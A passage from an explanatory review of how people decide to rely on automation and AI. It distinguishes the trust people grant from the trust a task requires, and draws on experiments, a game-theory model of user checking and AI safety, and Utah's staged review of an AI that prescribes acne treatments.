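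Another result fits less well. Students who first learned the task by hand used the alert more than those who started with it, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the gap between trust and self-confidence. Perhaps doing the task by hand first showed them how much effort the alert would save. Saving effort lowers required trust, but neither rating measures the effort saved.

In the second experiment, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. The third experiment came closer to a good test because it changed how difficult the task seemed without changing its actual difficulty. People's use of the automation was related to how hard they felt they were working, but it was also related to changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence, and a change in either one could change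 that gap.

Time pressure has similar effects. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated aid's advice. With 12 seconds per decision instead of 25, people were worse at telling good advice from bad and reported a higher workload. Showing them more about how the aid worked raised their trust and made them more accurate, but did not offset the harm from having less time.

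The loss of accuracy could mean that people relied on the aid more or that they relied on it less. Suppose an aid is right 80 times in 100, and someone with plenty of time accepts 76 of its 80 good recommendations and rejects 10 of its 20 bad ones, making 86 correct decisions. If time pressure leads them to accept everything, they get 80 right. If it instead leads them to reject 10 more good recommendations, they get 76 right. A change in required trust should move people's acceptance of good and bad advice in the same direction, so studies need to report the two separately.

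Irlenbusch describes a 2021 experiment by Jung and Seiter in which people under time pressure became less confident in their own forecasts and more willing to rely on an algorithm. Lower self-confidence means lower required trust, so this is a fairly direct example of required trust affecting reliance, provided that time pressure did not also improve people's opinion of the algorithm.

### Risk and stakes

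Experiments that vary risk have found opposite effects on how much people rely on machines. In a 2010 route-planning task by Perkins and colleagues, people relied on the automation less when the scenario involved greater driving hazards. In a 2012 convoy experiment with 40 participants, Lyons and Stokes found that people relied on the automated tool more when the risk of attack was higher.

The alternatives available to participants may explain the difference. Lyons and Stokes's participants had to choose between the tool and a human adviser. Greater danger gave them a reason to choose the adviser they thought was more accurate, but not to demand more of the tool than of the human, because an ambush would be equally bad whichever adviser they had followed. The human's advice in that experiment also conflicted with the record of earlier attacks, which gave participants a reason to doubt it.

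Pearson and colleagues used a similar convoy task but measured trust. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the intelligence officer more, while their trust in the map was unaffected. Lyons and Stokes measured reliance instead, so the apparent contradiction between the two results may not be real. Pearson and colleagues also asked students how risky the situation seemed instead of making it riskier for some of them. A student persuaded by the officer's warnings might therefore have seen more risk *because* they trusted the officer.

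A 2017 experiment by Chancey and colleagues came closer to a proper test. They varied how reliable an automated aid was, and told some participants that poor performance would keep them in the laboratory longer without extra pay. Trust helped explain how participants responded to the aid's alerts, but only among those who risked having to stay longer.

This pattern would arise if people followed an aid only when their trust in it met a required level. Suppose their trust ranges from 0.60 to 0.90. If mistakes have no consequences and people require only 0.50, everyone follows the aid, and differences in trust don't affect reliance. If the risk of a longer session raises the requirement to 0.75, only the more trusting half follow it. This pattern distinguishes required trust from granted trust much better than a drop in reliance under risk would. However, people who risked a longer session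 may just have paid more attention to the aid and so given more considered ratings of it.

Studies of AI advisers have not found the same thing. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, found that the stakes did not significantly change how people's trust and other judgements of the advice related to their intention to rely on it. However, participants only said what they would do, so they could not lose money by following bad advice.

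*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants had AI advice and some did not, and some people in each group had stakes attached to their answers. The advice improved accuracy by 5.8 percentage points without stakes and by 7.4 with them, but the difference was not significant. Stakes also did not significantly change how much the advice discouraged people from saying they didn't know, but the estimate was imprecise. With stakes, this effect might have been anywhere from 3 points smaller to 10 points larger.

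Stakes did reduce the effect of AI advice on people's confidence in their answers, by 10.5 points. Fike and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2024 experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues. People trusted AI less relative to humans when the risk was high, but risk affected their stated trust more than their reliance.

If danger mainly raised required trust, reliance should have changed and trust should have changed little, which is the opposite of this result. Either these people expected more mistakes from the AI when the stakes were high, or their trust ratings partly reflected worry about the consequences.

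### Pay, blame and control

Paying people for accurate decisions raises the stakes without changing the machine's performance. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people who earned more for better performance relied on an algorithm's advice more than people on fixed pay. According to the threshold formula, higher stakes should raise required trust, or leave it unchanged if doing the task alone takes no effort, so a change in required trust does not by itself explain the greater reliance.

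Participants may have liked making their own decisions. Ivanova-Stenzel, also cited in the survey, found that people underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were, and argues that people were reluctant to give up authority. If deciding for oneself is a pleasure worth v rather than an effort c, the threshold becomes q + v/S. Someone who is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8) and values making the decision at v = 2 requires a machine that is right 90% of the time when the stakes S are 20. When the stakes are 200, they require only 81%, because the pleasure of deciding is small compared with the money.

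Higher pay can therefore lower required trust for people who enjoy a task and raise it for people who find it a chore. Researchers could easily test this prediction by asking people beforehand how much they would pay to make the decision themselves, or to avoid making it. Without their answers, the prediction is another way to explain any result after the fact.

Blame changes how much a person stands to lose from a machine's mistake. Irlenbusch reports that Allen and Choudhury found more aversion to algorithms among experienced workers, who felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Delegating to a machine can also reduce blame. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, people treated someone who had delegated a task more leniently after a bad result if a machine had failed, but not if another person had. Hüholt and Szech found that participants delegated moral choices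 with real consequences for donations more often to AI than to another human. Someone who expects to escape blame by delegating may use a machine they hardly trust.

Self-confidence is another part of required trust that experimenters can change without changing the machine. Dargnies and colleagues, in the same survey, found that managers often failed to delegate hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overestimated their own skill. Feedback on their own errors made them delegate more. The algorithm had not improved, so the obvious explanation is that they now required less of it. Having managers rate the algorithm before and after the feedback would show whether seeing their own mistakes had also raised their opinion of it.

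Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton's *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* reports an experiment for the US Navy in which people lost very little by checking an alarm. Sixty students operated a simulated drill, which earned them 3 units of minerals a second. The alarm told them when a cart in a hidden window might be ready. They earned 100 units for sending off a ready cart and lost 50 for sending off one that was not ready, but they always had to look at the cart first.

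The alarm had four versions, all equally good at telling ready carts from unready ones. The least sensitive detected 67% of ready carts and gave false alarms for 3% of the others, while the most sensitive detected 91% and gave false alarms for 15%. Students responded to about 97% of alarms overall, and false alarms did not deter them. The number of times they checked the cart after an alarm rose with the number of alarms.

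This is sensible if looking at the cart takes two seconds. The student then gives up 6 units of drilling for a chance at 100, so looking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a ready cart is above 6%. All four alarms were right more than half the time, far above that threshold. Zuniga and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a computer model that learned from the rewards and behaved much like the students. But every student had the same rewards, and nobody measured trust. To show that the rewards caused the behavior, the researchers would have to make students lose more by looking, which they planned to do next.

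### What signal detection can separate

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much weight people give to a machine from their choices alone. It describes how people tell a signal, such as a faulty product, from noise when the evidence is ambiguous. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested 60 students on a simulated quality-control task. The students saw a rectangle and decided whether to accept or reject the item it represented. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified the item.

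Each student rejects items longer than a certain cutoff. A student who takes the light seriously uses a lower cutoff after a red light than after a green one. The gap between the two cutoffs measures how much weight the student gives to the light, and it is zero for a student who ignores it.

The best cutoff depends on how much likelier a given length must be for a defective item than for an intact one before rejecting it pays. This ratio is:

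β = (chance the item is intact ÷ chance it is defective) × (cost of rejecting an intact item ÷ cost of accepting a defective one)

Students gained one point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. These mistakes therefore left them 2 and 3 points worse off than a right answer would have. Since 40% of items were defective, the best β without a light was 0.6/0.4 × 2/3 = 1.

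The better of the two lights was right 87% of the time. A red light meant an 82% chance of a defect, which lowers β to about one seventh, and a green light meant only a 9% chance, which raises it to about 7. If accepting a defective item becomes twice as costly, both values of β halve and both cutoffs move by the same amount towards rejecting more items, so the gap between them stays the same. In principle, then, the gap shows how much weight people give to the machine, and the position of the two cutoffs shows how they respond to the payoffs.

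The table compares the best gaps with the students' average gaps, in standard deviations of the rectangles' lengths. "Accuracy alone" is the best a student could do without the light.

| Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the light | Best gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 69% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 87% | 69% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 87% | 87% | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Students with the harder rectangles and the more accurate light gave the light only about half the weight they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability compared with the machine's.

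If so, the problem was at least partly one of demand. The best gap depends on a person's own accuracy as well as the machine's, so for the same light it is 3.9 for one group and 1.7 for the other. A small gap can therefore mean low trust in the light or high self-confidence. The students' ratings don't settle which explanation is right. They rated the better light 5.4 out of 7 and the worse one 3.9, and those with the harder rectangles rated their own ability lower than the others. They had noticed both differences but did not adjust their cutoffs enough.

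Blame would also affect the gap. Suppose students lose one extra point whenever they make a mistake by following the light. They should then be less willing to reject items after a red light or accept them after a green one. For students with the harder rectangles and the better light, the best gap falls from 3.9 to 3.2, even though they trust the light as much as before. An experimenter who didn't know about the blame would conclude that they trusted it less.

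The method also misses some effects of stakes. Multiplying all the gains and losses by ten leaves β unchanged, because β depends only on their ratio. The students also looked at every rectangle, so we can't tell from the gap whether someone would trust the light enough to stop looking. And since the payoffs never changed, the experiment doesn't test whether people move both cutoffs together when they do.

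Elder et al., in *Knowing When to Pass*, studied betting decisions under payoffs that rewarded taking risks. When the AI was more reliable, people made more accurate decisions and relied more on its advice to pass, but they were no more likely to follow its advice to bet. Their general inclination to bet did not change either. When payoffs already encourage betting, people may need very little trust in an AI to follow its advice to bet, but much more to follow its advice to pass. If so, under payoffs that reward caution, the AI's reliability should matter more when it recommends betting than when it recommends passing.

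## Is it better to raise the trust people grant or to lower the trust they need?

The answer depends on whether the machine is already good enough for the task. Suppose a manager uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to answer customers' emails. The manager trusts it at 0.80, meaning they expect it to get 80% of the replies right, but letting it send replies unread requires trust of 0.90, so they read every reply first. If the agent actually gets 95% right, the manager is wasting time, and seeing its record might correct their opinion. If it gets only 85% right, a demonstration that raised their trust to 0.92 would lead to over-reliance. It would be better to lower the requirement, for example by letting the agent answer only questions about opening hours. If that requires trust of 0.75, the manager can rightly stop reading those replies without trusting the agent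 more.

Designers use explanations, confidence displays, training and track records to change how much trust people grant. They use undo buttons, previews, narrow permissions, logs and quick ways to check the machine's work to change how much trust people need.

### Helping people judge the machine

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies of the first strategy published since 1992. It leaves out studies that tried to increase trust without comparing it with what the machine could do.

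Displays of the machine's confidence and updates on its reliability generally helped people trust it appropriately. But some displays of uncertainty added to people's workload, and in one study unreliable cues led people to trust the machine too much. Telling people about a machine beforehand could also help. When Khastgir and colleagues explained what self-driving vehicles could and couldn't do, people trusted both the more and the less capable vehicle more, but had fewer accidents with the less capable one. Perhaps they had learned when to take over, which matters more for safety than their overall level of trust.

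Explanations of how a machine reaches its answers had mixed results. In one study they helped only when the machine was unreliable, and in another they helped less when the task was harder. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see more of a system's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in. Users who are told a machine's method still have to work out what it implies about the machine's accuracy.

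A good track record helps only if people give the machine credit for it. In one study, people thought a machine whose reliability had fallen from 100% to 80% was less reliable than one that had always been 80% reliable. They also gave machines too little credit for improving. A product that starts badly and improves may therefore get less trust than it deserves.

Most of the studies tested only whether people trusted a better machine more than a worse one. Suppose two machines deserve trust of 0.60 and 0.90, and people give them 0.85 and 0.95. They rank the machines correctly but trust the first one far too much. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies and only two studies in medicine. In many other medical papers, researchers had tried to increase trust regardless of how good the system was.

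Designers could also build machines that detect misplaced trust. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI systems will often need to estimate how much people overtrust them and counteract it, citing experiments in which people overtrusted AI when making grave decisions. Okamura and Yamada had already tried something similar, showing people a cue only when they relied on a machine too much or too little. These people did better than others who constantly saw information about the machine's performance.

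A machine that corrects overtrust should also take into account how much trust the decision requires. If a manager trusts an agent at 0.95 and it deserves 0.85, a warning is useful before a reply that requires 0.90, because 0.85 falls short. If the reply requires only 0.70, the manager can rely on the agent anyway and the warning is just a nuisance. The agent must also estimate its own accuracy well, and whatever causes it to give a bad answer may also cause it to overrate that answer.

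Newer evidence suggests that transparency can take more attention than it is worth. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous computer tasks like those in the earlier experiment by Ranes and colleagues. This time the automation estimated each aviator's workload and either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. In half the sessions, a display showed what the automation was doing and why.

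The display increased workload and did not significantly increase trust, and aviators understood the situation better without it. Tatasciore and Loft's participants benefited from seeing more about an aid, but the extra information was directly useful to them because they had to judge the aid's advice, while the aviators had other work to do. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving such displays off by default and letting aviators call them up.

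Letting aviators choose whether to hand over a task increased their trust, and they spent less time watching automated tasks unnecessarily. But the measures of trust included reliance and where the aviators looked, as well as a questionnaire. The aviators may have thought better of automation that took over only with their consent. They may also have needed less trust in it, because they could refuse a handover at a bad moment.

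### Making trust less necessary

*Trusting Your Agent Is Overrated*, a 2026 essay on the website of the investor South Park Commons, makes the most explicit case for lowering the trust people need. Its writer works with an AI agent called Alex and wonders whether to let it run their inbox. Alex is capable and seems well aligned with the writer's goals, but one bad email to a customer could do real damage, and Alex works at hours when nobody is watching.

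The writer's rule is to act when the trust supplied exceeds the trust demanded. Supply comes from credibility, evidence and alignment (compatible incentives). Demand comes from the stakes and from opacity, or how hard it is to see what the agent is doing and reconstruct why it acted. Companies usually try to increase supply, but the writer thinks they would gain more by reducing demand. They could let users edit an email after sending it, separate read and write permissions, make logs easy to access, and increase an agent's responsibility in stages.

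"Supplied" here describes what the agent and its maker offer, such as a good reputation or a free trial, not the trust a user grants.

The essay also says that action scales with the ratio of supplied to demanded trust, but it gives no units or data. Without a common scale, nobody can tell whether a given amount of credibility is enough for a given amount of danger. The size of the ratio is also arbitrary. If supply is 8 and demand is 4, the ratio is 2, but adding one point to every score reduces it to 1.8. The added point doesn't change whether supply exceeds demand, which is all the rule needs, so the ratio adds nothing to it.

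Opacity, too, can affect both the trust users need and the trust they grant. Users need less trust in the agent if they see a planned email in time to stop it. Reading a log a week later mostly shows them how good the agent is, which may raise or lower the trust they grant. The formula also leaves out how well users would do without the agent and how much effort it saves them.

Even so, the advice to reduce demand is sound. The operator in the earlier example is right 80% of the time, with stakes of 20 and saved effort worth 2, so relying on the machine makes sense if it is right more than 70% of the time. If an undo button lets the operator correct half of the machine's mistakes with almost no effort, the required accuracy falls to 40%. A machine that is right half the time then becomes worth using for this job, which no explanation or advertisement could achieve.

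Making checks easier lowers the trust people need to use a machine with checks, but raises the trust they need to skip the checks, because skipping them saves less. With the same operator and a check that catches nine errors in ten, reducing the burden of a check from 1 to 0.2 lowers the accuracy needed to use the machine with checks from 32% to 22% and raises the accuracy needed to skip them from 92% to 98%. Quick checks should therefore lead people to use a machine for more things but accept less of its work unchecked. A company that counts every check as a sign of distrust would mistake this for failure.

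Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful. If it can only read emails, it can't send a bad one, but it also can't reply to anyone. Previews and consent requests take time. If a machine already deserves enough trust, correcting the user's opinion of it usually takes less effort than adding safeguards.

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and machines, combine the two strategies. They argue that designers should arrange joint work so that people can assess the machine's trustworthiness as they go along. In their approach, a machine should be observable and predictable, which helps people judge what it will do, and directable, which lets them step in when they don't like what it does, so they need less trust to begin.

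### Why cheap checking can make machines safer

Whether users check an AI can also affect how safe developers make it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy those who do well. It defines trust as checking the AI less often.

Users and developers play a game over several rounds. A developer makes either safe or unsafe AI. Safe AI costs more to make, while unsafe AI can bring a penalty. Users can always use the AI, never use it, or check it every round and stop using it after an unsafe result. They can also start by checking every round and then either check less often after three safe rounds in a row, or stop using the AI after three unsafe rounds and only occasionally check whether it has improved.

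The table shows average payoffs per round over ten rounds. As in the paper's simulations, the user gains 4 from using safe AI and the developer gains 4 when the AI is used. Making the AI safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1. Unsafe AI reduces the user's payoff by 0.8 a round, and each check reduces it by 0.5. Users who have cut back on checking still check a quarter of the time.

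| User's strategy | User, safe AI | User, unsafe AI | Developer, safe AI | Developer, unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses it | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never uses it | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Checks every round | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after safe results | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after unsafe results | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

Unsafe AI is better for developers than safe AI if users never check it, but much worse if users do. With these numbers, and if everybody at least tries the AI, developers do better with safe AI as long as more than about 11% of users check. Those checks also protect the users who don't check. But once AI is safe, each user does better by leaving the checking to others, and if too many do, developers switch to unsafe AI.

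Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes. If unsafe AI harms its users, developers can go on making it indefinitely while nobody uses it. If unsafe AI is better than no AI and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, everyone may use unsafe AI. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, everyone may use safe AI.

They conclude that safe, widely used AI needs both large enough penalties and checks that cost users little enough to do at least occasionally. The case for checking is clearest in their simulations, where the penalty is too small on its own to deter developers from making unsafe AI. When checks cost very little, all developers end up making safe AI. When a check costs 0.5, developers alternate between safe and unsafe AI as users check less and then more. When it costs 1, a quarter of the benefit from using the AI, most users stop checking, developers switch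 to unsafe AI, and users then abandon it. When simulated users learned by trial and error, AI stayed safe at somewhat higher checking costs because some users kept checking.

In the model, a large enough penalty on unsafe developers keeps the safe outcome stable even if no users check. This is partly because unsafe developers incur the penalty whether or not a user notices a problem. If regulators depended on users to report problems, the expected penalty would shrink as users checked less, and safety would need both penalties and checking.

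The model doesn't include developers who start by making safe AI, then make it less safe once users check less. A real company could do this, which would make reduced checking riskier than the table suggests.

Defining trust as reduced monitoring makes trust easy to observe but mixes the trust people grant with the trust they need. A user may check less because the AI seems better, because mistakes matter less, or because checking has become too hard. In the simulations, when checking is hard, many users at first "trust" the AI completely, just before developers start exploiting them. The model still strengthens the case for making checks easy, because easy checks can give developers a reason to make AI that deserves more trust, as well as helping users catch mistakes.

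### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot program in Utah uses both strategies. In October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI prescribe acne treatments to patients who hadn't seen a doctor. Patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI scores the acne and chooses a medicine. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, for Becker's Hospital Review, that physicians would review the AI's work in three stages.

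Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions lowers the trust patients need by limiting what the AI can prescribe and to whom. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the AI can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot is for adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes, among others, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. Under these limits, the wrong cream will usually do little harm. The limits protect less against a wrong diagnosis, because if the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, even a harmless cream could delay the right treatment.

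A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician looks at no fewer than 10% of prescriptions once a month. (In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser puts the second group at about 500.)

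Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that to move on after the hundredth patient, the AI must have agreed with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time. It must also never have missed a "hard stop", a patient who shouldn't have the drug and whom it should refer to a physician at once. The state's AI office must then approve the next stage.

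The second stage requires much more trust than the first. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription, but in the second, the patient may have used the cream for days before anyone reviews the prescription. The results from the first 100 patients therefore have to show that the AI can be trusted without a physician checking its prescriptions beforehand.

If the AI and the physicians agree on 95 prescriptions out of 100, that is only modest evidence, because the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The evidence on hard stops may be weaker still, because it depends on how many patients with hard stops turn up. If there are 20 and the AI catches them all, it might still miss as many as 14% in the long run. The company also says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could be much stronger evidence if those cases resembled real patients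 and included enough hard stops.

By the last stage, review serves mainly to show whether the AI is getting worse, because a monthly look at one prescription in ten will miss most individual mistakes and find the others late. Review will also be slow to show a decline. Suppose the AI makes mistakes in 2% of cases and a physician reviews 100 cases a month. If the rate doubles, the physician should find about four mistakes a month instead of two, but four or more would turn up about one month in seven even if the rate stayed at 2%.

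Critics object to this loosening. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent before the acne pilot began, warned that human review in several such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI shouldn't practise medicine alone and that he doubted it could meet the high standards required to do so. Episodic review may well be enough for eight acne creams, but it would be much harder to defend for drugs that can cause serious harm in a week.

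The state has added protections that don't depend on a physician catching the mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to report adverse events within 24 hours and forbids it to disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm from the AI's outputs. Liability makes patients less vulnerable by giving them a chance of compensation, and it gives the company a reason to prevent mistakes, as the penalty does in the game model.

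### Do safeguards make people careless?

An undo button helps only if somebody notices the mistake. In the earlier example, it lowered the required accuracy from 70% to 40% because the operator corrected half of the machine's mistakes. If the operator grows careless and corrects only one in ten, the requirement rises to 67%. Someone who still believes it is 40% will use a machine that is right half the time, even though they would do better working alone.

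According to Wischnewski and colleagues, people who can accept or reject each piece of a machine's advice should need less trust than people who hand over the whole task. But if they become complacent and accept everything, cooperation turns into delegation, and they need more trust than they realise. Vogl and colleagues note that automation can cause boredom and lapses in vigilance when it leaves operators too little to do. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* similarly neglected their second navigation system.

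Carelessness isn't inevitable, though. The students in Zuniga and colleagues' experiment kept responding to alarms because looking took little effort and could earn them a good reward. People find it harder to keep checking when the checks are tedious and almost never find anything. Skipping some may then be reasonable, as Moray argued about operators who watched reliable automation, but it is a mistake if people still count on the protection those checks would have given.

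Some safeguards work without anyone's attention. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them while its user is asleep, and Nolla's AI can't prescribe pills even if the reviewing physician is inattentive. Designers who expect users to become complacent should therefore rely more on narrow permissions and less on previews, logs and undo. The remaining danger is that people will feel safe enough to widen the permissions later.

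Where safety does depend on attention, an organisation can measure how attentive its reviewers are. It can add known mistakes to the machine's work, count how many the reviewers find, and correct the rest before they do harm. If reviewers find three in ten, the organisation should set the required trust on the basis that review catches three in ten mistakes, whatever rate its procedures specify.

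This matters for the Utah pilot because a careless physician who approves nearly everything will agree with the AI more than 95% of the time, and that agreement would count towards reducing the review. The agreement rate would be much more informative if some physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.
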